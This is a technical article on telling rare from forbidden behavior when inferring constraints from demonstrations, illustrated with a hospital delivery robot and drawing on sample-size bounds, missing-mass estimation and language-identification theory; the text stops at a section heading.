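# Telling rare behavior from forbidden behavior with finitely many demonstrations

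## Why a missing action is ambiguous

Constraint inference from demonstrations is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers the rules of a task from recordings of someone who already follows them. Engineers use it when they cannot write the rules down in full. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car merging onto a highway, where the safe gap to the next car changes with speed, traffic and weather. Good drivers keep the right gap without being able to state the rule, so it makes sense to look for the rule in recordings of their driving. But these recordings show only acceptable behavior, so the program has no examples of violations and must infer what it means when an action never appears.

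Suppose a hospital wants a robot to carry supplies from a ground-floor store to the wards. Porters steer it by remote control through 100 recorded deliveries, none of which goes through the service corridor behind the kitchen. The recordings don't show whether the corridor is forbidden or just rarely used. It may be off limits, perhaps because staff move oxygen cylinders through it. Or the porters may be allowed to use it but seldom do, because it is better than the main hallway only when the visitors' lift is out of order.

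Robotics teams work with data of this kind. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) describes a delivery robot that learns to cross a scene with obstacles and moving people from only a few human demonstrations. *Contrastive Label Disambiguation for Self-Supervised Terrain Traversability Learning in Off-Road Environments* (2023) gives a firm positive label to the ground a vehicle has driven over and only provisional labels to the much larger remainder. Seo, Sim and Shim (2023), in *Learning Off-Road Terrain Traversability with Self-Supervisions Only*, train on past driving routes with one-class classification, which learns what one category looks like without counterexamples. Counterexamples would help, but somebody would have to break the rule to produce them. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality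 and Counterfactual Regularization*, make this objection to earlier methods that need a second data set from possibly rule-breaking policies, because such data can be hard or dangerous to collect on a real system.

### The robot's task in formal terms

Researchers usually describe a task like this as a Markov decision process. It consists of the *states* the robot can be in (such as its position and whether it carries a load), the *actions* available in each state, the probability that an action leads to each possible next state, and a *reward*, which is a number attached to every step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For the delivery robot, the reward might be minus one for each second that passes, so that a faster delivery scores higher. A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, for choosing actions. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states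 and actions that one run produces, and a *demonstration* is one recorded trajectory of a demonstrator who obeys all the constraints, such as one porter's delivery.

Most of this research assumes the reward is known. Liu and colleagues explain that many pairs of reward and constraint would fit the same recordings, and that fixing the reward leaves only the constraint to infer.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a constraint as a set of state-action pairs that must not occur. It can rule out states (any position inside the corridor), actions (driving in reverse anywhere) or features (crossing a wet floor anywhere). This choice determines how much a learner can infer from one recording. A run across a wet lobby shows that wet floors are allowed throughout the building if the learner works with features, but only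 that the lobby is allowed if it works with positions.

A *hard constraint* is one that the demonstrator never breaks. Zhang and colleagues write it as a condition that holds with probability one at every time step. A *soft constraint* assigns each step a cost and caps the expected total for a run, so a high-cost step is acceptable if it is rare enough. A hospital that tolerated one corridor trip in twenty deliveries would have a soft constraint. A recorded corridor trip would then prove little, because the porter may have been using part of that allowance. The hospital's rule here, if it has one, is hard, so one recorded trip would prove that the corridor is open.

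A penalty for using the corridor can't always replace a ban, even when both explain the same demonstrations. Liu and colleagues show this with a small calculation. Suppose the short route through the corridor has a reward of 10, the long route has a reward of 9, and the demonstrator always takes the long route. A ban on the corridor explains this, but so does a penalty slightly above 1, say 1.2, which lowers the short route's reward to 8.8. In another building where the long route's reward is only 8.6, the ban still keeps the robot out of the corridor, but the penalty doesn't, because 8.8 is higher than 8.6. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, raise the same concern about cars, which must avoid collisions outright rather than trade them off against a shorter trip.

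### When an absence would settle the matter

A behavior is *permitted* if the true constraint allows it and *forbidden* otherwise, whether or not anyone ever demonstrated it. Its *occurrence probability*, p, is the chance that a single demonstration contains it. The *support* is the set of behaviors with p > 0. The assumption that every permitted behavior has p > 0 and every forbidden behavior has p = 0 connects the demonstrations to the constraint. If it holds, the support is the same as the permitted set.

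Liu and colleagues tie the first half to bounded rationality, the idea that people settle for satisfactory choices and so take every feasible action now and then, including poor ones. The maximum-entropy model of a demonstrator, common in this field, has the same effect because it gives every feasible trajectory some probability. The second half means that the porters never break the rule. Scobee and Sastry's method depends on this, because a single recorded violation eliminates a true constraint from the list of candidates, and the learner may then settle on a laxer one. Real recordings sometimes contain violations, but the hospital example assumes there are none.

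No two runs follow the same line to the millimeter, so any exact path has probability zero, whether or not it is permitted. The assumption therefore makes sense only for behaviors coarse enough to recur, such as "enters the corridor". When Scobee and Sastry worked with recordings of people walking, they first divided the floor into one-foot squares.

The learner does not observe the support itself, only the behaviors that occur in the first n demonstrations, which form a part of the support that grows with n. If the runs are independent and there are finitely many distinct behaviors, then with probability one every permitted behavior eventually occurs, and from that run onward the observed set equals the support, and therefore the permitted set. But no particular n guarantees this, and the log does not show when it has happened. Under the assumption that the support equals the permitted set,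 a behavior outside the support is forbidden, but one outside the observed set may just be rare. The term "support" can obscure this difference, because some work uses it for the observed set. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026), for example, uses it for the state-action pairs that occur in the recorded trajectories.

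In the hospital, we can't tell from 100 deliveries that avoid a corridor whether it is forbidden or rarely used. If it is forbidden, porters never take it (p = 0), so all 100 deliveries are certain to avoid it. If they take it once in 200 deliveries on average, there is still about a 60% chance that all 100 will avoid it.

Chou and colleagues counted the constraints that remained possible in a case small enough to enumerate. Their agent crosses a five-by-five grid by the shortest route that avoids a hidden unsafe region. Any of the 25 cells might be unsafe, which gives 2^25, or about 33.5 million, candidate constraints. One safe demonstration cut the number to 262,144, and four cut it to 256, or 2^8. The four demonstrations never visited eight of the cells, so the safe runs alone are compatible with every combination of safe and unsafe cells among those eight. Chou and colleagues then used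 the agent's preference for short routes, which implies that any shorter route it didn't take must cross an unsafe cell. That left 3 candidates. No further demonstration could separate them, because no task on the grid has a shorter route that passes through just one of the two cells still in doubt.

A demonstrator who always picks the best route violates the first half of the assumption. If the corridor is permitted but always slower, such a porter has p = 0 for it, and even a million recordings would not contain it. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call state-action pairs like this non-critical, meaning that the expert never chooses them and would gain no extra reward by doing so. Even complete knowledge of the expert's policy does not reveal whether they are forbidden. Yue and colleagues leave them out of the inferred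 constraint because they are looking for the smallest constraint that explains the behavior. This is a convention, so the corridor may still be off limits. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, face the same problem. They see no clear way to choose between two constraints that differ only in states the expert never visits.

### What each error costs

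A learner that has to decide anyway can make two kinds of mistake. It can treat a permitted behavior as forbidden (a *false constraint*) or a forbidden behavior as permitted (a *missed constraint*).

If the robot treats an open corridor as closed, the hospital loses a few minutes on some trips, and if the lift fails, the robot stands still even though it has a usable route. This loss of useful behavior is called *over-conservatism*. If the robot treats a closed corridor as open, it drives in among the oxygen cylinders. The second error is often worse, but it is also more likely to be noticed, because somebody will meet the robot in the corridor. A false constraint is harder to discover because it keeps the robot away from the place where it could learn that the constraint is false.

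A learner that forbids everything unseen will never miss a constraint, and it can end up doing this by accident. Scobee and Sastry point out that if any set of state-action pairs can be a constraint, the best-fitting one always forbids every pair absent from the demonstrations. Ruling out an unseen alternative makes the demonstrated choices look more probable, so the fit never gets worse.

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, present a deliberately strict method. It allows only policies that amount to a mixture of the demonstrated ones, and they prove that all of these are safe. They also prove that the allowed set cannot be larger without further assumptions, because for each policy outside it, some constraint fits all the demonstrations and forbids that policy. If the method describes policies by the places they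 visit, no mixture of runs that avoid the corridor enters it, so the method forbids entering the corridor even if doing so is harmless.

Kim and colleagues object that a learner confined to replaying old behavior may do very badly on a new task. A constraint that forbids every action the expert did not take, rather than only unsafe ones, transfers poorly when the reward changes. The objection is fair, but their own method allows more behavior only by requiring more information. It requires the reward the expert was pursuing and a reasonable class of candidate constraints, while Lindner and colleagues' method does not require the reward.

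Both errors occur in practice, sometimes with the same algorithm. Papadopoulos and Vouros gave several methods the same 40 violation-free human demonstrations for each of four simulated robot tasks. One method, VICRL, estimates how likely each action in each state is to be allowed. On a navigation task, it had an average safety cost of 63 per episode. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm run without a constraint, had costs of 57 and 61 in its two configurations, so the inferred constraint did almost nothing to prevent violations. On a button-pressing task, VICRL reduced the cost to 35, compared with more than 430 for PPO, but its reward fell to −14, while the human demonstrators scored +14 at zero cost. These scores are only rough evidence about either error, because they vary widely across the three random seeds per method and reflect difficulties in training the policy as well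 as errors in the inferred constraint.

Scobee and Sastry's experiments come closer because they compare the inferred constraints with the true ones. In a simulated grid with 100 demonstrations, their method missed a real ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The agents were traveling from the left corner to the right one and had little use for that move, so Scobee and Sastry call its absence "unsurprising". The hospital example raises the same problem, but here we know the action was forbidden. Missing the ban does no harm while the robot keeps the same destination, but it could do a lot of harm once the robot has to travel the other way.

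Sixteen volunteers were also recorded walking around an obstacle on the floor, and the method inferred the blocked squares from their paths. It found the obstacle but left some of its squares open and marked three open squares as blocked. The method accepts a new constraint only if it improves the fit by more than a set threshold. A lower threshold would have identified more of the obstacle, but might also have marked more open squares as blocked.

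## How many demonstrations it takes to see a rare action

Suppose the porters are allowed to use the service corridor and do so in one delivery out of 100, so p = 0.01. Each recorded delivery then avoids the corridor with probability 1 − p = 0.99. If the routes are independent of one another, the chance that all n recorded deliveries avoid the corridor is (1 − p)^n. For 100 deliveries that is 0.99^100, or about 37%, even though a log of that length contains one corridor trip on average.

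To find out how many recordings would be enough, the hospital first has to choose δ, the risk it will accept that a permitted action is still missing from the log. It then needs (1 − p)^n ≤ δ. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / −ln(1 − p).

With p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 2.996 / 0.01005 = 298.1, so it takes 299 deliveries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one corridor trip. For small p, the denominator is almost equal to p, so the requirement is roughly 3/p. Raising the chance to 99% increases the requirement only to 459 deliveries, while an action half as common needs about twice as many recordings.

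### The rule of three

The hospital doesn't know p, but after n deliveries with no corridor trip, it can solve the same formula for p to find how common corridor trips could still be. If p were so large that (1 − p)^n fell below 5%, a log without corridor trips would be surprising, so the largest plausible p at that level satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The solution is close to 3/n.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand made this shortcut, the *rule of three*, well known in medicine with their 1983 article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule when they read of a complication rate of zero, and stated it for samples of more than 30. For 100 deliveries, the rule gives an upper limit of 3%, close to the exact 2.95%. For ten deliveries, it gives 30%, while the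 exact limit is 26%.

The 95% means that if the true p is above the limit, fewer than 5% of logs of that length will lack the action. It does not mean that p has a 95% probability of being below 3%, which would depend on what the hospital believed beforehand. The limit is also not an estimate of p. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, describes a case where people use it as one. Regulators have companies apply the rule to assign a frequency to side effects that never appeared in the trials, which overstates how common some of them are.

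More recordings lower the upper limit of the interval, but the interval always includes both zero and the small positive values next to it, which is a problem for constraint inference. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where 99% of residents report no burglaries. Burglary there is at least rare, but the count alone can't establish that there was none.

### Many actions at once

Suppose a robot has 50 permitted but uncommon actions available in a building, such as using side doors, ramps or a goods lift, and each has a 0.01 probability of appearing in any one delivery. After 100 deliveries, the expected number still unseen is 50 × 0.366, or about 18. A learner that forbids everything unseen would wrongly forbid about 18 of them.

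The 299 deliveries that were enough for one action are not enough for 50. Each still has a 5% chance of being absent, so two or three probably will be, and if the actions occur independently of one another the chance that at least one is absent is about 92%. The *union bound* gives a safe sample size. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, so the chance that any of m actions is missing is at most m(1 − p)^n. Setting this to δ gives

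n ≥ ln(m/δ) / −ln(1 − p),

which is 688 deliveries for m = 50 and δ = 0.05. The bound holds even if some actions tend to occur together. It also grows slowly, because m enters only through its logarithm: 5,000 such actions would need 1,146 deliveries.

| Occurrence probability p | Chance of absence from 100 demonstrations | Demonstrations to see one such action (95%) | Demonstrations to see all of 50 such actions (95%) |
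|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | below 0.01% | 29 | 66 |
| 0.05 | 0.6% | 59 | 135 |
| 0.01 | 37% | 299 | 688 |
| 0.005 | 61% | 598 | 1,379 |
| 0.001 | 90% | 2,995 | 6,905 |

The rule of three needs the same correction. Its 95% confidence applies to a corridor chosen before anyone reads the log. If an engineer reads the log to find which of 50 catalogued actions are missing, and wants limits that hold for all of them together, each limit has to use δ/50 in place of δ. After 100 deliveries, this raises the upper limit from 3% to 6.7%.

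### Where p comes from, and what counts as a sample

Porters take the service corridor only when the visitors' lift is out of order. For such an action, p is the probability that the situation arises times the probability that the porter then takes the action. If the lift is out in 5% of deliveries and porters then choose the corridor 10% of the time, p = 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, and it takes 598 deliveries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one corridor trip. The lift works in most of those deliveries, so they can't show what porters do when it is out. A log of 100 deliveries contains about five with a broken lift, and it would not be surprising if no porter took the corridor in any of those five.

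So a behavior can be common in its own setting and still almost never appear in the log. The value of p alone doesn't show why the behavior is rare, which matters if the robot will later work somewhere with an unreliable lift.

The formula also depends on the recordings being independent. Suppose the lift is broken all day on 5% of days, and the porters make 20 deliveries a day. A log of 100 deliveries then covers five days, so the relevant sample size is five, and the chance that the log includes no day with a broken lift is 0.95^5, or 77%. Somebody who treated the 100 deliveries as independent would calculate 0.95^100, or 0.6%, and wrongly conclude that the log almost certainly includes one.

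Steps within one delivery are even more closely related. A robot that records its position once a second produces 600 readings in a ten-minute delivery and 60,000 in 100 such deliveries. But each reading is nearly a copy of the one before, and if the lift works throughout a delivery, none of that delivery's readings is evidence about the corridor. We therefore define p for a whole demonstration.

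### A limit on every decision rule

A better algorithm can't reduce these numbers if its only evidence is the action's absence. The proof compares two hospitals. The corridor is forbidden in the first hospital, while in the second it is permitted and has occurrence probability p. Deliveries in the second hospital that avoid the corridor look just like those in the first. A learner receives n recordings from one of the hospitals and has to decide which hospital they came from.

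If a corridor trip appears, the answer is clear. If none appears, the recordings are equally compatible with both hospitals, and all a rule can do is choose a probability a of answering "forbidden". (A rule that always gives the same answer has a = 0 or a = 1.) In the first hospital no trip ever appears, so the rule misses the constraint with probability 1 − a. In the second, no trip appears with probability q = (1 − p)^n, so the rule imposes a false constraint with probability at least aq. Raising a reduces the first error and increases the second. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at a = 1/(1 + q), and both are then

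q/(1 + q) = (1 − p)^n / (1 + (1 − p)^n).

No rule has a worst-case error below this limit. When p = 1/n, the action appears on average once in the whole log, q is about 37%, and the limit is about 27%. Every rule is then wrong at least about 27% of the time in at least one of the two hospitals.

The formula treats the two errors as equally bad. A hospital that worries more about oxygen cylinders than about slow deliveries can choose a different value of a, but this raises the risk of a false constraint. If the hospital keeps the risk of a missed constraint to 1%, the risk of a false one is at least 0.99q, or 36% in the same example.

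If n stays fixed while p shrinks, q approaches 1 and the limit on accuracy approaches 50%, the accuracy of a coin toss. So no number of recordings is enough for every possible p. Every action with p > 0 still appears eventually, because in that case p stays fixed while n grows. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) resolves a similar apparent conflict in the theory of classification by distinguishing impossibility theorems, which concern a fixed sample size, from convergence theorems, which concern what happens as the sample size grows to infinity.

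The proof relies on the two hospitals' other deliveries looking alike. A learner can do better than the limit if a ban on the corridor affects the other deliveries too, for instance if porters wait twenty minutes for a lift repair when there is a short cut beside them. Methods based on *violation mass*, the share of trajectories that would break a candidate constraint if it did not exist, use this kind of evidence.

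### How much remains unseen

We don't know p for an action that has never appeared, but we can estimate the total probability of all unseen actions. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, define the *missing mass* as the sum of the probabilities of all outcomes that did not occur in the sample. For example, if the possible outcomes are a, b, c and d, and three draws give b, c, b, the missing mass is p(a) + p(d). The missing mass is also the probability that the next draw will be an outcome not yet seen.

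The standard estimate of the probability that the next draw will be an outcome not yet seen is the number of outcomes that occurred exactly once, divided by the number of draws. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and gave most of the credit to Alan Turing. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a straightforward justification for it, but the details are lost because Good later forgot them.

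Suppose the hospital labels each of its 100 deliveries by route and finds seven routes, with counts of 60, 25, 10, 2, 1, 1 and 1. Three routes occurred once, so the *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next delivery takes a route not in the log is 3/100, or 3%.

*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) explains why this works. If we remove one delivery from the log, its route will be missing from the other 99 only if that route occurred exactly once. Repeating this for every delivery gives three "new" routes in 100 trials, with the removed delivery serving as a fresh one each time. The only flaw is that each removed delivery is compared with 99 deliveries instead of 100, which makes the estimate slightly too high on average, by at most 1/n.

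One log can still be well off the average. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh derive an approximate formula for the expected squared error, which for the hospital's counts gives a typical error of about 2 percentage points on an estimate of 3%. Their result for the worst case over all distributions corresponds to about 8 points for 100 draws, and they prove that no estimator can bring that much below 5 points. An older guarantee that they quote, which holds with a chosen probability, is useless at this scale. At 95% probability, it allows an error of more than 500 percentage points for 100 draws, although the missing mass can't exceed 100%, and it still allows 79 points for 10,000 draws.

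The missing mass can be much larger than the rule of three might suggest. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) works out the case of K equally likely types. With 100 equally popular routes and 100 deliveries, about 37 routes remain unseen, and together they account for about 37% of future deliveries. The rule of three's 3% bound does not apply to their combined probability, because these routes were selected for not appearing in the 100 deliveries. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of routes seen exactly once by the number of deliveries. About 37 routes are seen once in such a log, so the estimate is also about 37%.

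An engineer deciding whether to keep recording may want to know how many new routes to expect. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) sets out a related formula, *Good–Toulmin*, that estimates this from the same counts. If the number of further draws is t times the number already made, the estimate is t times the number of outcomes seen once, minus t² times the number seen twice, plus t³ times the number seen three times, and so on with alternating signs. For 50 more deliveries in the hospital (t = 0.5), this gives 1.5 − 0.25, or about 1.25 new routes. The formula can become unstable when t is greater than 1. For 200 more deliveries (t = 2), the route with 60 recordings alone contributes −2^60, and the prediction is about minus a quintillion new routes.

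All of this assumes independent draws. Pananjady and colleagues consider a single long run that stays in the same state at most steps and occasionally jumps to a random one. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely states and a 1% chance of a jump at each step. In 1,000 steps the run visits about 11 states, so more than 99% of the probability is still unseen. But the run usually stays in a state for many steps, so hardly any state occurs exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the unseen probability is therefore below 1% on average, which wrongly implies almost complete coverage.

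One remedy for correlated steps is to leave out each step and a window of its neighbors before checking whether its state is new. The squared error then shrinks roughly in proportion to T/n, where n is the number of steps and T is the *mixing time*, the number of steps the process needs to forget where it started. So n correlated steps give about as much information as n/T independent ones. Counting each delivery route as one observation avoids correlation between steps within a run, but separate runs can still be correlated, for example when a lift stays broken all day.

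### Why the estimate can't identify a constraint

Because the porters never break the rules, the missing mass contains only permitted behavior. The 3% in the hospital is therefore an estimate of how much permitted behavior the log lacks, and a learner that forbids everything unseen would probably forbid about 3% of what the porters do.

But the estimate does not show which routes make up the 3%. The service corridor might account for all of it, or the corridor might be forbidden and the 3% spread over thirty other routes with a probability of 0.1% each. The counts would look much the same in both cases. Even if no route occurs just once in the log, which makes the estimate zero, the corridor could still be permitted and porters could use it once in a thousand deliveries.

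If the demonstrations contained violations, the estimate would be even harder to interpret. *NOVA* (2026) addresses this problem for AI systems that generate both valid and invalid candidate discoveries. The Good–Turing estimate then covers unseen items of both kinds, so it is only an upper bound on the valid part.

### Missing mass in imitation learning

This ignorance is much less of a problem in imitation learning, where a program copies an expert's behavior without seeing the reward. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) give a learner N independent expert runs of H steps each. They first consider an expert who always takes the same action in a given state at a given time. *Behavior cloning* copies the expert in every state that appears in the data, so it can go wrong only in a state that no run visited at that time. Its average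 error rate is therefore at most the missing mass of the expert's states.

A state that the expert reaches with probability x contributes x(1 − x)^N to the expected missing mass, since the state must be absent from all N runs and then appear in a new one. This contribution is small for very common states, which are almost certainly in the data, and for very rare ones, which the expert hardly ever reaches. It is largest at x = 1/(N + 1) and never exceeds 4/(9N). With |S| states in total, the expected missing mass at each step is therefore at most 4|S|/(9N). For a hospital floor divided into 50 zones, this bound is 22% after 100 deliveries and 2.2% after 1,000.

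One mistake can lose the learner all the reward from the rest of the run, so an error rate of ε per step can lose up to about εH² in reward. The total loss is therefore at most on the order of |S|H²/N. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on this rate in general, even one that can ask the expert what to do during its own runs. Their hardest case gives nearly every starting state a probability of 1/(N + 1), the same level of rarity that produces the 27% limit. Knowing how actions change the state does help, because the learner can then recover from some of its mistakes.

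These bounds are reassuring for a robot that will keep doing the porters' job under the same conditions. If a corridor matters in only one delivery in a thousand, a wrong guess about it hardly affects the robot's average score. But the bounds don't help determine whether the corridor is forbidden, because they weight each gap in the data by how often the expert would have encountered it. A robot with a new destination may need the corridor every day, even if the porters rarely did.

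### Continuous behavior and the estimated support

Unlike routes and zones, which can be counted, positions, speeds and joint angles vary continuously. In 1980, Devroye and Wise proposed a method that can handle such data, for detecting abnormal behavior in a system when only normal observations are available. As Calder, Park and Slepčev (2021) describe it in *Boundary Estimation from Point Clouds*, the method draws a ball of radius r around each of the n observations and takes the union of the balls as the estimated support. A new observation outside every ball is classified as abnormal.

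For the delivery robot, each recorded position would make a disc of floor of radius r around it acceptable. If r is too large, the discs extend into forbidden areas and the learner misses part of the constraint, while too small an r leaves gaps between recorded positions that the learner treats as constraints. Devroye and Wise proved that the estimate converges to the true support if r shrinks to zero as n grows, but more slowly than n^(−1/d), where d is the number of dimensions.

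This condition is a continuous version of the (1 − p)^n calculation. A ball of radius r inside the support has a probability p roughly proportional to r^d, and the chance that n observations all miss it is (1 − p)^n. This chance goes to zero only if n·r^d grows without limit. Covering the whole support takes a number of balls proportional to 1/r^d, and a union bound over them adds a logarithm, so r must be of order (log n / n)^(1/d). Calder and colleagues report that Cuevas and Rodríguez-Casal later showed that this is the best rate for the method under certain smoothness assumptions.

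Because of the exponent 1/d, reducing the error takes more observations in higher dimensions. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the error takes four times as many observations for positions on a floor (d = 2) and 64 times as many for the six joint angles of a robot arm (d = 6).

The argument also needs a minimum probability near every point of the support. *On standardness and the non-estimability of certain functionals of a set* (2023) defines this condition, *standardness*, as requiring that a ball of radius ε around any point of the support have probability at least aε^b, for some positive constants a and b. Without this minimum, part of the permitted region could be visited so rarely that the method's balls would need arbitrarily many demonstrations to reach it. Until they did, the method would class a porter who went there as abnormal.

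## What identification with probability one promises

Researchers on language learning have studied the problem of the missing action under other names since the 1960s. A child hears mostly correct sentences, and adults rarely list the incorrect ones, so the child has to infer which unheard sentences are wrong. Their theory treats a *language* as a set of strings, so its theorems also apply to permitted sets.

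| Language learning | Constraint inference |
|---|---|
| String | Trajectory |
| Language | Permitted set |
| Collection of languages | List of candidate permitted sets |
| Positive examples | Demonstrations |
| Guessing too large a language | Missed constraint |
| Guessing too small a language | False constraint |

The learner knows the list of candidate permitted sets and can assume that the true one is on it. The list and the set of possible behaviors may both be infinite, but it must be possible to number the entries of each 1, 2, 3 and so on, so a trajectory here is a coarse description such as a route.

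### Gold's criterion and Angluin's condition

In 1967 E. Mark Gold proposed a criterion of success called *identification in the limit*. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) presents it as a game. An adversary chooses one candidate as the true permitted set and shows its members one at a time, in any order and with any repetitions, as long as each appears at least once. After each example, the learner names a candidate. It succeeds if, from some finite point on, it always gives the same correct answer, though nobody tells it when it has reached that point. To identify the whole collection, it must succeed for every candidate and every order.

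Suppose the hospital has two candidate sets of permitted routes for porters, one with only the main hallway and one that also includes the service corridor. A learner succeeds in both cases if it outputs the hallway-only set until a corridor trip appears and the larger set afterwards. A learner that starts with the larger set fails if the corridor is forbidden, because every hallway trip also fits the larger set and no example will contradict it.

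The learner therefore has to avoid naming a set that is too large. In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out when this is possible. Her condition requires every candidate L to have a *tell-tale*, a finite set T of behaviors in L such that no smaller candidate inside L contains all of T. Once all of T has appeared, the learner can name L knowing that the true set is not a smaller candidate inside it. In the hospital, a corridor trip is a tell-tale for the larger set. The hallway-only set has no smaller candidate inside it, so a hallway trip is enough. A countable collection is identifiable in the limit if and only if it satisfies this condition and some procedure can list the tell-tales.

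A finite list of candidates always satisfies the tell-tale condition. To build a tell-tale for a candidate L, take each smaller candidate inside L and pick one behavior that L permits and the smaller candidate doesn't. The behaviors picked form the tell-tale. Infinite lists often fail the condition. Gold showed that no learner can identify a collection that contains every finite set and at least one infinite set, which rules out most of the standard families of formal languages.

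*A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari, 2025) gives an example of failed identification that translates directly into constraints. There are infinitely many behaviors, and either all of them are permitted or exactly one is forbidden. The candidate "everything is permitted" has no tell-tale, because any finite set of behaviors leaves out infinitely many others, and a candidate that forbids only one of those contains the whole finite set.

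The adversary can withhold one behavior until the learner classifies it as forbidden. The learner must eventually do so, because otherwise it would fail when the behavior is forbidden. The adversary then shows that behavior, withholds another that has not yet appeared, and keeps repeating the process. If it also works through the full list of behaviors along the way, every behavior eventually appears. The true set is then "everything is permitted", but the learner has output a wrong candidate infinitely often.

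### Random demonstrations with a known distribution

Porters are not trying to mislead the learner, so it is reasonable to hope that random demonstrations make the problem easier. Whether they do depends on what the learner knows about the probabilities. In a line of work that James Horning began in 1969, each candidate set comes with a single known distribution, so the learner knows exactly how often each behavior in a set L should occur if L is the true permitted set.

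Identification with probability one, also called *measure-one* identification, requires the learner to succeed only on a set of demonstration sequences with total probability one, rather than on every possible sequence. Horning proved that this weaker requirement makes a large family of grammars learnable. *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* (Clark, 2001) presents a more general proof, which covers any collection of candidates that a program can list, provided that a program can also decide which behaviors belong to each candidate.

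The proof puts all behaviors in a fixed order, and all candidates too. Take a candidate L and look only at the first j behaviors. A log of n independent demonstrations misrepresents L on these behaviors if it contains one that L forbids or lacks one that L permits. If L is the true set, a forbidden behavior has probability zero of appearing. Let p be the probability of the rarest permitted behavior among the first j. Each permitted behavior among them is absent with probability at most (1 − p)^n, so by the union bound

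probability that the log misrepresents L on the first j behaviors ≤ j(1 − p)^n.

The learner knows the distribution that belongs to L, so it knows p and can calculate how many demonstrations bring this bound below 2^(−j). It does this for each of the first j candidates and sets d(j) to the largest result. Given n demonstrations, it finds the largest j for which d(j) ≤ n and names the first candidate on its list that agrees with the log on the first j behaviors.

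Clark uses the *Borel–Cantelli lemma* to show that the learner settles on the right answer. If the probabilities of a sequence of events have a finite sum, then with probability one only finitely many of the events happen. The probabilities here are below 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on from the point where L enters the calculation, so their sum is finite. The log therefore misrepresents the true candidate at only finitely many values of j, with probability one. The learner always names L after the last of these values, once j is also large enough to distinguish L from every candidate listed before it.

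The rarest behavior determines how long this takes. With j = 10 and p = 0.01, the bound falls below 2^(−10) after 919 demonstrations. With p = 0.001, it takes 9,230. The learner can calculate this number in advance and use it to decide when an absence has lasted long enough to count as evidence. It can therefore succeed on the collection with at most one forbidden behavior, because it can use the known distribution to calculate how soon the seventeenth behavior should appear if everything is permitted.

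A maximum-entropy model of the demonstrator puts constraint inference in this setting, because a known reward and a candidate constraint determine the probability of every trajectory. The learner's conclusion therefore depends on those probabilities. Suppose the model gives the corridor p = 0.01, but porters actually use it once in 10,000 deliveries. Then 919 deliveries have a 91% chance of including no corridor trip, and the learner would take this absence as strong evidence of a ban.

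Clark extends the result to demonstrations that are not independent, provided the process is *stationary and ergodic*. Roughly, this means that its statistics don't drift over time and that the observed frequency of each behavior converges to its probability. A process that picks one string at random and repeats it forever is an extreme violation of this condition, and no learner could discover the rest of the language from it. But the extended proof shows only that the chance of a misleading log tends to zero. The formula j(1 − p)^n relied on independence, and the weaker assumption gives no formula to replace it. If the lift breaks down for months at a time, the process can be ergodic and still take years to show what porters do without the lift.

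Clark treats the limit as a side issue because he is concerned with what a learner does with a finite amount of data.

### Random demonstrations with an unknown distribution

In 1988 Angluin studied a setting closer to the hospital's. The demonstrations are still independent random draws, but the learner knows only that the distribution's support is one of the candidates, and the probabilities on that support can take any positive values. Kalavasis and colleagues restate her result that if a collection fails the tell-tale condition, then for every learner there is such a distribution on which the learner fails to identify the permitted set with probability at least 1/3. So if a collection can't be identified in Gold's game, random sampling doesn't make it identifiable in this setting.

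This seems surprising, because random examples aren't chosen to mislead the learner. Charikar and colleagues explain it with a version of Angluin's argument. Take any order x₁, x₂, x₃, … in which the adversary might show the permitted behaviors, and give x₁ probability 1/2, x₂ probability 1/4, and in general xᵢ probability 2^(−i), adding the probabilities if a behavior is repeated. The support of this distribution is the permitted set. A behavior that the adversary withholds until step 1,000 and shows only once has probability 2^(−1000), so a long delay in the adversary's order becomes a low probability for the random demonstrator.

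Suppose some learner succeeded with probability above 1/2 on every distribution with the right support. A second learner could supply it with examples by repeatedly tossing a coin until the first head and passing on xᵢ if the head comes on toss i. These examples are random draws from the distribution just defined, so the second learner also succeeds with probability above 1/2, whatever order the adversary uses. It can avoid using the coin by working through all possible sequences of tosses and naming the most common answer. This learner then identifies the collection in Gold's sense, which is impossible if the tell-tale condition fails.

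Horning's and Angluin's probabilistic settings are easy to confuse because both use independent random demonstrations from a distribution whose support is the permitted set. But of the two, only Horning's makes the collection with at most one forbidden behavior identifiable with probability one, because the distributions are fixed first and the learner can be designed around them. In Angluin's setting the learner is fixed first, and every learner fails on some distribution with rare behaviors. A claim that constraints are "identifiable from random demonstrations" is therefore incomplete without the setting.

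### A rate for every distribution, or none

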